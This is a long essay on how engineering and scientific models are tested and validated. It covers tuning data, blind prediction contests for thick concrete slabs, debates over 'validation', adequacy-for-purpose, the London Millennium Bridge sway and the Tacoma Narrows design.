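Comparing a model with a crude method quickly shows whether a test is demanding. The National Research Council does this with forecasts of the daily high temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. Someone who predicts that tomorrow's high will equal today's is right to within 14°F on 90% of days. The National Weather Service, which uses computer models and more data, is right to within 6°F equally often. A weather model that came within only 14°F that often would therefore have shown almost no skill, however reasonable that tolerance might sound. Forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with the weather that followed, while bridge engineers may have only one or two load tests to compare with theirs.

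### Whether data used for fitting can also count as evidence

Load tests are expensive, so engineers would like to use the first one both to set the stiffness of the bearings and to support the model. Many scientists consider this circular. Climate modellers have to tune some uncertain quantities, and a common view in their field is that agreement with the data used for tuning can't build confidence in a model. Steele and Werndl (2013) argue in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* that this is far from obviously true.

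They distinguish two claims. The first is that the data can support one set of parameter values over another within the same model. Hardly anyone disputes this, because that is what calibration consists of. The second, which the British philosopher John Worrall has resisted, is that the same data can also support the model as a whole over a rival. He wrote that if someone uses data to construct a specific theory within a general framework she already accepts, the data support the specific theory but not the framework. On this view, a sag of 40 mm supports a bearing stiffness of 16.3 MN m/rad if the bearings are the cause, but it is no evidence that they are the cause.

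Steele and Werndl reply with Bayesian probability. To find how strongly a model predicted the data, one averages over all its possible parameter values, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand:

P(data | model) = Σ P(data | parameter value) × P(parameter value | model).

The model with the higher average gains support. Its average may be higher because more of its versions fit the data, or because the versions that fit are more plausible.

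The footbridge is an example of the second case. Suppose the engineer thought beforehand that the bearing stiffness was equally likely to be 0, 8, 16 or 24 MN m/rad, but gave steel of 260 GPa only a one in a thousand chance. Suppose also that a sag of 40 mm is at all likely only with bearings of 16 MN m/rad or steel of 260 GPa, and has the same probability, p, in either case. The average probability of the sag is 0.25p for stiff bearings and 0.001p for stiff steel. The sag therefore favours the bearings by 250 to 1, and the same reading also sets their stiffness at 16 MN m/rad.

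Worrall answers that in such cases only some of the data determine the parameters, and the rest support the model. Steele and Werndl object that splitting the data this way throws away information about the parameters. For the footbridge, it would leave no data to support the model, because the only reading is needed to determine the one unknown.

Steele and Werndl find the same reasoning in published climate research. Harvey and Kaufmann compared climate models that included both natural and human influences with models that included only human ones. They used past temperatures both to estimate the cooling effect of aerosols, the small particles that reflect sunlight, and to compare the two groups of models. Every version in the best-performing set included natural influences. According to Steele and Werndl, using the same data for both purposes was legitimate.

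They acknowledge that their argument has limits. The evidence supports a model only relative to particular alternatives. The sag is evidence for stiff bearings over stiff steel, but not over a girder that the handrails have stiffened, which is also plausible. To support a model outright, one would have to compare it with every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. It is also a mistake to count the same evidence twice. A detective who names a suspect because of an earring at the crime scene can't then cite the earring as further evidence of the suspect's guilt. Similarly, once the engineer has taken the 40 mm into account, she can't become more confident because the fitted model gives 40 mm.

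Steele and Werndl point out that Mayo's approach also allows using data twice, as long as the test is severe. The first load test severely tested the claim that only the steel differed from the design, because steel's stiffness can't plausibly be far from 200 GPa, and the claim failed. The load test hardly tested the stiff-bearing model, because that model could have matched any sag from 10.4 mm (fully clamped ends) to 52.1 mm (free ends) with a suitable bearing stiffness.

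In later work the two philosophers accepted more of the usual rule against double use of data. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, find that parts of the rule hold under cross-validation, in which the analyst fits the model to most of the data, predicts the part left out, and repeats the process leaving out a different part. In *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl conclude that the rule is too crude, and that how to revise it depends on one's theory of confirmation. Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, defends a weaker version, in which a successful prediction supports a model more than a successful fit does, but only under certain conditions.

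Steele and Werndl seem right about the logic, but engineers still have a good practical reason to hold data back. The Bayesian calculation works only if the analyst can say how plausible each parameter value was before she saw the data, and people who have spent months adjusting a model rarely remember everything they tried. Testing the model's prediction of a measurement that nobody has made yet doesn't depend on their memory.

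### What happens when experts predict blind

In a blind prediction contest, the organisers describe a structure, collect predictions and only then load it. In EPFL's *Blind Prediction Competition*, for example, entrants had until 30 April 2026 to predict how stone walls would behave in tests planned for May. Entrants in such contests can't adjust their models to match a known result, and comparing their predictions shows how much experts disagree when given the same information.

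One of the most revealing tests took place at the University of Toronto in 2015. Evan Bentz organised it with Michael Collins, one of the engineers who had studied the Sleipner failure. The team built a strip of concrete slab 4 metres thick, 25 centimetres wide and 19 metres between supports (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020, *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs*). One side had no stirrups to resist shear. According to the University of Toronto's *Shear brilliance*, the organisers contacted about 350 research groups and engineers around the world.

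The prediction contest received 66 entries. The predicted failure loads for the side without stirrups ranged from 250 to 3,773 kN, and the slab failed at 685 kN. Half the entrants predicted 1.5 to 5.5 times the real strength, and overestimates are dangerous because they can lead engineers to build slabs that are too weak.

The design codes disagreed almost as badly. The 2014 code of the American Concrete Institute gave 2,615 kN, nearly four times the measured value, while the Canadian code gave 675 kN, or 99% of it. The American formula dated from the early 1960s and was based on tests of members with an average effective depth of only 34 centimetres. In a cracked slab, the rough faces of a crack grip each other and transmit some of the shear. Thick slabs have wider cracks, so the faces grip less and the slab fails at a lower stress. The American formula left out this effect until the institute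 added it in 2019. The Canadian rule rests on a theory that Collins had helped to develop, but the rule was in print before the test, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the result. It was less accurate about where the crack that broke the slab would start, predicting 4.5 metres from the support when the actual distance was 5.7 metres.

The overall winners, Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues, predicted 745 kN, which was 9% too high. They describe their method in *Prediction of Shear Failure of Large Beam Based on Fracture Mechanics*. The organisers had given the concrete's compressive strength but not its tensile strength or its fracture energy (the energy needed to open a crack), so the team estimated these from general formulas. After the contest, they varied the size of the finite elements and got strengths from 646 to 906 kN with simple elements, and from 603 to 784 kN with more complex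 ones. Varying the concrete's properties at random from place to place gave 544 to 907 kN. The contest counted a prediction as good if its error was within 10%, and the winners could easily have missed that target because their own uncertainty was much larger.

In a second contest, at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021, the beam was 3.56 metres deep, and the best of 59 entrants came within 2.7% of its strength without stirrups. In *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test*, Xu, Dönmez and colleagues (2023) call contests of this kind a lottery, because the entrants again knew little about the concrete beyond its required compressive strength. They ran one model with three realistic sets of properties, all consistent with the measured compressive strength, and it predicted failure at 511, 673 and 884 kN, which ranged from 3% to 79% too high. From the scatter in earlier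 tests, they estimated that an entrant had about a 0.9% chance of coming as close as the winner. If each of the 59 entrants had that chance independently, there was about a 41% chance that at least one would come that close. The winner's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the winning method is good.

Xu and colleagues favour fracture mechanics and worry that the contests will discredit it, so they have a stake in the argument. They write that the winners in both contests used no fracture mechanics, but Cervenka and colleagues, who won in Toronto, describe a model based on it. Xu and colleagues' own close match to the Berkeley result came after the test, from the best of the three sets, and they accept that it doesn't validate their model. The comparison to a lottery is also weaker for beams with stirrups. On the side of the Berkeley beam with stirrups, the same three sets gave strengths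 that differed by only 10%, compared with 73% on the side without them.

Missing data can't explain most of the spread in Toronto, either. In simulations by both the winners and Xu and colleagues, plausible differences in the concrete changed a single model's predictions by a factor of about 1.7. The highest of the 66 entries was 15 times the lowest, so most of the spread must have come from the entrants' choice of models and how they used them. Shear in thick concrete without stirrups is unusually hard to predict, whereas the major codes give almost identical answers for bending. But a client normally commissions only one analysis and can't know beforehand whether it will be wrong by 9% or by a factor of five.

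## Whether a model can be validated at all

The engineers who entered the Toronto contest could compare their predictions with a broken slab, but hydrologists who model the groundwater around a planned nuclear waste store have to predict its flow over thousands of years, which is too long for anyone to check the result. Even so, reports on the store proposed for Yucca Mountain in Nevada often called such models "verified" or "validated". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. Much of their argument would apply equally to models of steel and concrete.

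They used "verify" in its everyday sense of showing that something is true. They had no objection to checking a program against an exact solution, which they preferred to call bench-marking, but pointed out that agreement between two calculations is no evidence about the ground. Their argument has five steps:

1. Natural systems are open, so something outside the model can always interfere.
2. Nobody fully knows the inputs.
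3. Errors can cancel, so a faulty model can give the right answer.
4. Different models can fit the same data equally well.
5. A correct prediction therefore doesn't prove that the model behind it is true.

They concluded that measurements can confirm a model, but only ever partially.

### From groundwater to bridges

Oreskes and colleagues explain openness with the example of an author who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her promise was sincere but incomplete. A model of an aquifer is open to unforeseen circumstances in the same way, unlike a proof in symbolic logic, which is a closed system.

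A bridge is also an open system, since a lorry may hit it or a flood may wash away the soil under its foundations. But its designers and owners can keep out many outside influences or make them harmless, whereas nobody can limit the rain that falls on an aquifer. Expansion joints let the deck lengthen on a hot day without straining the girders, a weight limit keeps heavy lorries off, and inspectors look for rust.

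The difference in inputs is larger. A groundwater modeller needs values for hydraulic conductivity (how easily water passes through the rock) across a whole region, but has measurements from only a few places. Each measurement describes a small volume of rock, while a single element of the model may be kilometres across, and modellers generally don't know how values at the two scales are related. Drilling more holes can change how the water flows, and knowing the values perfectly would require mining out the region.

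Engineers know the stiffness of a steel girder to within a few per cent because the mill controls the steel's composition and tests samples. They know much less about the soil under the foundations, or about damping, which determines how quickly a bridge stops vibrating. In *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, Low and Burnton, engineers at the British firm Arup, advise caution with textbook values for the damping of steel footbridges.

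Errors can cancel in any model. In the footbridge model, a stiffness that was 15% too low offset the error from a coarse mesh. Oreskes and colleagues accept that establishing every part of a model independently could rule this out. Engineers can do part of this by refining the mesh, weighing the load and testing a bearing in a laboratory. Each check leaves fewer errors that could cancel one another.

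A failed test is also hard to interpret. Every prediction depends on both the main hypothesis and auxiliary hypotheses about inputs, instruments and so on, and the failure alone doesn't identify which of them is wrong. The measurements may also be at fault. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, mentions a case in which modellers re-analysed a model for two months before discovering that someone had misinterpreted the data.

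Other evidence can sometimes distinguish two models that fit the existing data equally well. Oreskes and colleagues therefore go too far in thinking that scientists can choose between such models only on grounds such as simplicity, elegance or personal preference. A vibration test could distinguish the two fitted footbridge models, for example, and what engineers know about other steel already counts against one of them. Underdetermination is much harder to resolve when no feasible measurement would distinguish the models. If two groundwater models make the same predictions for the next fifty years but diverge after a thousand, today's hydrologists can't make the measurement that would decide between them.

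The fifth step concerns a logical mistake called **affirming the consequent**. If an author always stays at home when it rains, finding her at home doesn't prove that it is raining, because she may also have decided to work at home on a sunny day. An engineer makes the same mistake if she concludes that her model is correct because it predicted that a bridge would sag 40 mm and the bridge does sag 40 mm.

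The same objection applies to every scientific theory, including well-tested ones, so it gives no reason to trust a groundwater model less than Newton's laws. To compare them one needs probabilities. Suppose an engineer thinks her model has a 50% chance of being accurate enough. An accurate model would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and an inaccurate one 10% of the time. If hers passes, the probability that it is accurate rises to

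(0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.90.

If the model then passes an independent, equally demanding test, the probability rises to 0.99. The probability never reaches 1, but few engineering decisions require that. Repeating the first test would hardly raise it, because an inaccurate model that passed once would probably pass again.

Oreskes and colleagues accept most of this. They write that a model becomes more probable as confirming observations grow in number and variety. They object to words like "validated" because these imply that a model either passes or fails and encourage modellers to announce a pass. They had never seen the statement "the empirical data invalidate this model" in a paper. They would rather call a model's fit excellent, good, fair or poor.

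Oreskes and colleagues draw their most worrying evidence from real groundwater models. Hydrologists often calibrated a model on half their data and checked it against the other half. The check usually failed, so they adjusted the model again, which turned the check into more calibration. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five studies in which researchers compared a model's predictions with what had happened years later. None of the models had predicted accurately. Some misrepresented how the system worked, and in other cases conditions changed in ways the modellers did not foresee.

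Five cases are a small sample, but they contrast clearly with bridges. When researchers loaded old concrete bridges to failure, the usual calculations predicted their strength fairly well. The same logical objections apply in both fields, so the difference in trust must come from the record of predictions and from how much engineers can measure and control.

### What "validated" means

Rykiel, an ecologist, replied that validation is meant to show that a model is acceptable for its intended use, not that it is true. By his definition, a model is acceptable if it meets specified performance requirements. The modeller has to state the purpose, requirements and context before the test. A new context requires a new validation, but the earlier result still holds for the earlier context. The footbridge test, with its tolerance of 0.6 milliradians for the end rotation, was a validation in this sense.

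He also pointed out that changing the word would achieve little. His dictionary listed "confirm", "corroborate", "validate" and "verify" as synonyms, so "confirmation" is no more modest a term than "validation".

Rykiel distinguishes operational validity, whether a model's output matches the real system well enough, from conceptual validity, whether the theories and assumptions behind the model are correct or at least justifiable. A model can have either without the other. The ecologist Hal Caswell had already noted in 1976 that the same model could be validated as a predictor and refuted as a theory.

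This is a good defence of how engineers use the word, since ASME's standards also tie validation to intended use, but not of the official definitions that Oreskes and colleagues criticised. The US Department of Energy had defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", and the International Atomic Energy Agency had required a model to give a good representation of the actual processes.

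Oreskes and colleagues had also anticipated the weaker claim that a model is "adequate for a given purpose". They objected that if the purpose is to show that a waste store complies with the regulations, someone still has to ask whether the regulations are adequate. They were equally suspicious of the hydrologist C. F. Tsang's suggestion that when the data are too uncertain to meet a performance criterion, the criterion has to be changed to something more plausible but still acceptable. They asked who decides what is acceptable. An engineer whose model is off by 0.8 milliradians on the end rotation could likewise raise her tolerance to 0.9 and declare the model valid. Rykiel's rule that modellers must state their criteria makes such a change visible, but it doesn't guarantee that the original criterion was strict enough.

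### Adequacy for purpose

Oreskes and colleagues gave up on proving models true but still thought that evidence could confirm them. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, objects that confirmation is usually the wrong aim too, because modellers know from the start that their models are false. Nobody believes that the footbridge's bearings turn perfectly freely, and no measurement of sag will make that more probable. Seeking confirmation can also do harm, because an engineer who takes a good prediction of the sag as support for the whole beam model may trust its other outputs, where the same false assumptions matter more.

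Parker proposes testing whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose. She defines two kinds of adequacy:

- A model is adequate for a purpose **in an instance of use** if using it in that instance achieves the purpose.
- A model is adequate for a purpose **in a type of use** if, in uses of that type, the user is very likely to achieve the purpose.

A model can be adequate in a single instance by luck. The engineer who blamed the small sag on impossibly stiff steel still had the right bending moment after the bearings broke free, but he couldn't expect that to happen on his next bridge. Parker's example of adequacy for a type of use is a model of storm surges, the rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the sea will exceed hazardous levels at certain places within 48 hours. The model is adequate if they are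 very likely to get this right whenever they follow their usual method in their usual circumstances, which include working computers and a climate like today's. The likelihood required depends partly on what is at stake. Some purposes, such as teaching students geography, can be achieved to different degrees, and Parker describes models as more or less fit for them.

On this account, a good match between model and target is not enough. The model has to suit what Parker calls a **problem space**, which consists of the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the purpose. The footbridge formula, which is adequate for calculating the sag of a 20-metre beam, can become inadequate through a change in any of the five:

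| What changes | The new use | Why the formula is inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A stubby beam, 2 m long and 1 m deep | Deformation in shear matters |
| User | Someone who enters the load in kilograms instead of newtons | The sag comes out about ten times too small |
| Method | Using a stiffness fitted on a coarse mesh | The sag comes out at 61 mm instead of 52.1 mm |
| Circumstances | The owner has laid a heavier deck | The load is no longer 10 kN/m |
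| Purpose | Predicting whether walkers will make the deck sway | The equation doesn't contain time |

One of her own examples is a study of flood protection and water supply in the Dutch part of the Rhine delta. The modellers had to compare many policies for the rest of the century within a five-year programme, so a slow model would have been useless to them, however accurate.

Parker also disagrees with Oreskes and colleagues that errors that cancel are a hidden danger. She considers them one legitimate way for a model to be adequate, as long as they cancel reliably in the intended type of use. Weather forecasters, for example, correct a model's known biases after running it. Allowing errors to cancel makes evaluation harder, because nobody can decide whether one part of a model is good enough without knowing how the other parts, or later corrections, will affect its errors.

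The way a model is built can show whether it is adequate for a purpose. If a climate model represents the ocean as a slab with no internal motion, a scientist can tell without any data that it is inadequate for studying how ocean currents will change. Scientists can also test a model's components separately, for example by requiring that one variable stay within 5% of its measured value.

A direct test uses the model repeatedly as its users intend, for instance to forecast the output of some wind turbines, and counts the successes. The result means more if the sample is large and the cases weren't unusually easy. Often a direct test is undesirable or impossible, as with a model that predicts how radioactive material spreads after a reactor accident. Scientists can test such a model indirectly, on other materials in other places, but a success is only weak evidence if the test sites have simple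 terrain and the reactor's surroundings are more complex.

Parker leaves open how to combine all this evidence. The Rhine modellers answered yes to a series of questions about their model's design and performance and concluded that it was adequate, without explaining why those answers were enough. She thinks Bayesian or severe-testing methods might help, but doesn't work out how.

The philosopher Joel Katzav doubts that the standard is useful for climate models, because it is hard to show that they can predict long-term change to within a stated error. He would ask only whether their results are real possibilities, roughly those that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is also a purpose, and an easier one, so his proposal fits her account. She is right, but someone still has to decide whether the easier purpose is enough, which is close to what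 Oreskes and colleagues asked about regulations.

Parker gives a similar answer to the complaint that scientists sometimes want only an accurate representation. She says that accuracy can be a purpose too. Another complaint is that, on her account, a highly accurate model can count as inadequate because of its user's mistakes. She answers that the model is inadequate only in that use, and that the best remedy may be to improve the method or the circumstances.

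The objection that Parker undervalues accuracy is harder to answer. As computers get faster, the practical reasons for using a crude model should fade, and accurate models will serve the widest range of purposes. Parker replies that human limits will remain and that scientists have to choose among the models they can use today. But a model that gets the causes right also gives its user some reason to trust it for an untested purpose, whereas a record of success at one purpose may not carry over to another.

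Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, apply the same standard to data, which they regard as representations to be judged by their fitness for particular purposes. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that this standard can fail when the people who generate the data are not the people who use them. Wallis's example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of data about communities of microbes.

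Something similar could happen on the footbridge. Suppose the surveyor in the load test averages each reading over a minute to remove the deck's small vibrations. His data are adequate for estimating stiffness. Ten years later an engineer finds the file and wants to estimate damping, but the averaging has removed the vibrations she needs. The surveyor couldn't have evaluated the data for a purpose nobody had mentioned, and she may not know that he averaged the readings. The data are still correctly classed as inadequate for estimating damping under Parker's definitions, but neither the surveyor nor the engineer is well placed to recognize this. Engineers who use a program written by strangers can be in the same position.

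### The sway of the London Millennium Bridge

When the London Millennium Bridge, a slender footbridge across the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000, up to 2,000 people at a time walked on it, and the deck swayed sideways so much that many had to hold on to the balustrades. It closed two days later. According to *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an article in *Ingenia* by two engineers at Arup, which co-designed the bridge, the vertical movements were just what the design had predicted. The design calculations were therefore adequate for predicting how the bridge would move vertically under that crowd, but not how it would move sideways.

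People push sideways when they walk, to the left with one foot and to the right with the other. At two steps a second, the push to each side repeats once a second, or at 1 Hz. The sideways force is only about a tenth of the vertical one, and engineers had assumed that a crowd walking out of step would have a negligible sideways effect. A crowd of 300 to 400 had set a German footbridge swaying sideways by 1972, and demonstrators did the same to the Auckland Harbour Bridge in 1975, but few bridge engineers knew about these cases. The bridge was an open system in the sense Oreskes and colleagues described, and the interference came from the people walking on it.

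In the summer of 2000 Arup tested people on moving platforms in laboratories and then on the bridge itself, starting with a group of 100 in July. From the measured movement of the deck, the engineers calculated how hard the walkers were pushing. On average, each walker's force was proportional to the deck's sideways velocity and acted in the same direction:

F = kV.

Low and Burnton recommend 300 N s/m for k. If the deck is moving to the left at 0.1 metres a second, each walker therefore pushes it to the left with an average force of 30 newtons. This force adds energy to the motion, whereas ordinary damping removes it, so the walkers act as negative dampers.

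Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, write the total damping with N walkers on the bridge as

c_T = c₀ + Nσ̄,

where c₀ is the bridge's own damping and σ̄ is the average contribution of one walker, which is usually negative. The damping reaches zero at the critical number

N = −c₀/σ̄.

Any sway dies away if the number of people walking on the bridge is below a threshold, but above it each swing is larger than the last, until people find it too hard to walk normally. This explains why the sway on the opening day started when the bridge was crowded and died down when people left or stood still.

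Suppose the invented footbridge stands on slender columns, so that its whole 20-tonne deck can sway sideways at 1 Hz. Engineers measure damping against critical damping, which is just enough to bring a displaced structure back to rest without swinging past. If the footbridge has 0.5% of that, then

c₀ = 4π × 0.005 × 1 × 20,000 = 1,257 N s/m.

With σ̄ = −300 N s/m, the critical number is 1,257/300, about 4.2, so a fifth walker could make the sway grow. If the deck is 2 metres wide and the owner wants it to hold two people per square metre, the bridge must carry 80 walkers. It then needs damping of at least 80 × 300 = 24,000 N s/m, about 9.5% of critical damping.

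Arup considered stiffening the real bridge to raise its natural frequencies above the range that walkers could excite. The centre span swayed at 0.49 Hz, and tripling that would have taken nine times the stiffness, or more than ten times once the engineers allowed for the added weight. They added damping instead, designed for two people per square metre, compared with a peak of 1.3 to 1.5 on the opening day. AISC (2002), the American steel construction institute, reported that the plan was to raise the damping from about 0.5% of critical to around 20%. The repair stopped the sway, using dampers that included 37 viscous ones, which resist movement by forcing fluid through narrow passages.

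### Two explanations for one measured force

Arup's engineers thought people had fallen into step with the bridge. *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) describes their explanation and the repair, and calls the sway synchronous lateral excitation. In this account, a few steps happen to coincide and move the deck slightly. People find it more comfortable to walk in time with the movement, so their pushes match the bridge's natural frequency and make it sway more, which brings more people into step. Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005) modelled this idea mathematically in *Nature*. It became a standard example of synchronisation, and *Phase Transitions with Coupled Lasers Array, PhD Research Summary* (2025) still uses the bridge to introduce similar behaviour in lasers.

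Belykh and colleagues argue that the sway causes any synchronisation, not the reverse. They ask the reader to imagine two people in mid-step who are mirror images of each other, so that their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck moves a little to the left, one person's supporting leg becomes more upright and pushes less, while the other's leans further and pushes harder. The pushes no longer cancel, even though neither person has changed the timing of a step, and on average the difference acts in the direction the deck is moving. The physicist Brian Josephson had suggested something similar four days after the opening, comparing the crowd to people who try to keep their balance in a small boat and make it rock more.

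Arup's measurement fits both accounts, because Strogatz and colleagues also derived a force proportional to the bridge's velocity. This is an engineering example of underdetermination. The dampers' success doesn't show which account is right either. Extra damping would have stopped the sway if people had fallen into step, but concluding from the repair that they did would be affirming the consequent.

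Other evidence can help. Belykh and colleagues reviewed nearly 30 bridges that had swayed sideways under crowds. They list no direct evidence of synchronisation for eight of the 15 bridges with detailed reports, but that is only weak evidence against it where nobody recorded footsteps. Sensors on walkers' waists at a Japanese suspension bridge did show some matching of frequencies. Still, the study Belykh's team considers most definitive estimated that only 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. They add that the well-known video of the Millennium Bridge shows people's upper bodies moving together, which doesn't establish that their feet landed together.

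The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol provides stronger evidence. One of the researchers had fitted it with sensors before crowds returning from a balloon festival crossed it. The bridge swayed in two patterns at once, at 0.53 and 0.77 Hz. Neither frequency matched the average walking frequency, and people could hardly have been walking in step with both.

The researchers also simulated three kinds of walker, adding up to 275 of them to a bridge one at a time. The first kind couldn't synchronise, the second could synchronise weakly, and the third synchronised readily. In all three simulations, the sway began to grow at about the point where the total damping reached zero, and any synchronisation came later. Some of the researchers had previously used the third kind of walker to support the synchronisation account, with caveats, but they had kept the number of walkers fixed during each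 run.

The evidence favours negative damping as the trigger, but details remain unsettled. The simulations depend on the rule they assume for how people place their feet to keep their balance. In one example, walkers reduced the bridge's sway when they reacted to their velocity relative to the deck, but increased it when they reacted to their velocity relative to the ground. Limited laboratory evidence supports the second rule, and a real crowd may contain both kinds of walker.

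### Where the mechanism still matters

Arup could fix the bridge without settling why people pushed as they did, because the size of the dampers depended on the force per walker, the number of walkers and the properties of the bridge. The engineers still knew a good deal about causes, since they had measured when the force acted during each swing and understood how damping removes energy. If they had known only that crowds and sway occur together, they could have limited the crowd but couldn't have calculated the damping. So the case supports Rykiel's claim that a model can be useful without a correct mechanism, but only for the part of the mechanism that the calculation didn't use. In Parker's terms, the measured law was adequate for sizing dampers on this bridge, for crowds and frequencies like those in the tests.

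Low and Burnton note that the tests covered only frequencies from 0.48 to 1.03 Hz. In models by Belykh and colleagues, people walking at their normal pace can excite a long bridge that sways at 0.4 Hz, below that range. A designer who assumed that synchronisation was the cause might leave out dampers on such a bridge to save money, because people would be unlikely to slow their steps by the factor of about 2.5 that synchronisation would require. Belykh and colleagues call this a dangerous path, and the University of Bristol's *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained* also warns against relying on a bridge's frequency being far from that of footsteps.

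Arup's engineers didn't make this mistake, even though they favoured synchronisation. At 0.48 Hz they had seen people follow a snaking path across the deck, as passengers do on a rolling ship, without slowing their steps. Low and Burnton saw no lower limit to the frequency at which this could happen, so they proposed using 300 N s/m for bridges with lower frequencies too, until someone ran more tests.

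They did set an upper limit of 1.3 Hz, above which their rule sets k to zero, on the grounds that people can only walk so fast. The fastest marching unit in the British Army takes 140 paces a minute, which pushes sideways at 1.17 Hz. But in two of the three models that Belykh and colleagues simulated, the critical number was lowest when the bridge's frequency was about 1.3 times the walkers', or 1.3 Hz for people who push sideways at 1 Hz. If those models are right, a designer could follow the rule by stiffening a bridge to 1.35 Hz and leaving out the dampers, and bring the bridge close to its most vulnerable frequency.

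The mechanism also matters for managing crowds. If people walking in step caused the sway, stewards could prevent it by breaking up their rhythm. If the cause is negative damping, people walking out of step can start the sway too, and the owner has to add damping or let fewer people on. The trust that runs the Clifton bridge now closes it at the busiest times of the balloon festival, which works under either explanation.

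## Using a model beyond the conditions in which it was tested

The fourth premise is that the inputs are still right, and the omissions still harmless, in the conditions where the model is used. For the footbridge, the evidence comes from two load tests, both with 10 kN/m of still water on the deck. The owner wants to know how the bridge will behave with a heavier deck, under a moving crowd or in a gale. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) points out that nobody would need the prediction if the measurement already existed. A model's domain of validity rarely covers everything its users want, so they have to decide how far outside it they can go.

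### New values, new quantities and new regimes

The smallest step beyond the tested conditions is to a new value of something the engineer has already tested. If the owner lays a heavier deck that raises the load to 12 kN/m, the stiff-bearing model, which matched both tests, predicts a sag of 48 mm. Suppose the girder is 1.4 metres deep and its steel springs back fully from any strain (the fraction by which it stretches) up to about 0.14%. Even if the bearings turn freely, the most heavily stretched steel reaches a strain of only 0.09% at 10 kN/m and 0.11% at 12 kN/m. It would reach 0.14% just below 16 kN/m. The engineer can therefore trust the steel to spring back at the new load, but she has less reason to trust the bearings to stay stiff. The rust in them held against a moment of 97 kN m in the tests but must hold against 116 kN m under the heavier deck, and nobody knows when it will give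 way.

Using a model to predict a quantity that was not measured in the test can be riskier than using it for a new load. After the first test, two models of the footbridge both gave the measured sag of 40 mm, but their midspan moments differed by 97 kN m. The conditions were the same as in the test, so an engineer who checked only the range of loads would have seen no reason for concern.

A new regime is one where an effect that the model leaves out becomes large. The footbridge formula ignores deformation in shear. For a solid rectangular steel beam of depth h and length L, shear adds to the sag by a fraction of about

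2.5 × (h/L)².

If the beam is 20 times as long as it is deep, the error is 0.6%, which most load tests would miss. If it is only twice as long as it is deep, the error is 62%. An engineer could test a hundred slender beams, find excellent agreement every time, and learn nothing about how wrong the formula is for a stubby one. Similarly, the drug exposed an error in the heart-cell model that faster beats had not.

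A list of tested values describes a model's domain of validity poorly, because it doesn't show which predicted quantities the tests supported and can hide untested combinations. A bridge tested under a heavy load on a cold day and a light load on a hot day hasn't been tested under a heavy load on a hot day, when its deck has expanded and pushed against the bearings. If a model omits an effect the engineer knows about, such as shear, she can calculate how large the resulting error will become before she relies on the model. She can't do that for an effect she hasn't thought of, or one she thinks occurs only in other types of bridge.

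### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, knew that wind could destroy suspension bridges. It had already destroyed three well-documented ones, at Wheeling, Lewiston and Niagara. But those were smaller, lighter nineteenth-century bridges, and by the 1930s engineers had a better theory.

Older methods relied on a deep truss to keep the deck of a suspension bridge from bending under uneven traffic. **Deflection theory**, which the Austrian engineer Josef Melan developed, takes account of the way the deck and cables act together. The bridge's own weight pulls its cables tight, and a tight cable is hard to push out of shape. Suppose an uneven load bends the deck into a wave of height v, with a distance ℓ from one still point to the next. If the tension hardly changes, the load per foot needed to hold that shape is roughly

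[EI(π/ℓ)⁴ + H(π/ℓ)²] × v,

where EI is the bending stiffness of the deck and H is the horizontal pull in the cables. The first term comes from the deck and the second from the cables. Doubling ℓ cuts the deck's term to a sixteenth but the cables' term only to a quarter, so on a long bridge the cables do most of the work and a deep truss adds little.

This was correct and saved a great deal of steel. STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* traces its use from the Manhattan Bridge of 1909, where Leon Moisseiff applied Melan's work, to the George Washington Bridge of 1931, where Othmar Ammann left out almost all of the stiffening truss.

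At Tacoma the state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had designed a conventional bridge with trusses 25 feet deep and a main span of 2,600 feet, at an estimated cost of $11 million. The federal government thought this too expensive. Moisseiff proposed solid steel girders only 8 feet deep, and the final budget was $6.4 million. He also lengthened the main span to 2,800 feet (853 metres) and reduced the dip of the cables from 260 feet to 232. A longer span sounds like a strange way to stiffen a bridge, but the pull in a cable that carries a weight w per foot is

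H = wL²/(8f),

where L is the span and f the dip. For the same weight per foot, Moisseiff's cables would pull 30% harder than Eldridge's.

The girders of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge were only 1/350 as deep as the span was long. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, which Moisseiff had worked on with Ammann, had girders 11 feet deep on a shorter span. The cables at Tacoma were 39 feet apart, or 1/72 of the span, and no bridge had ever been so narrow for its length.

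Three engineers who reviewed the design in August 1938 noticed this. They had no time to check the stresses, but they wrote that the narrowness "should give no concern", because deflection theory had proved that the only limit was how far the deck would move sideways in the wind. They thought the span could safely be even longer. In effect, they relied on the theory to decide how far it could be extended. But the theory treats the wind as a steady sideways push and includes no force that depends on how the deck is moving.

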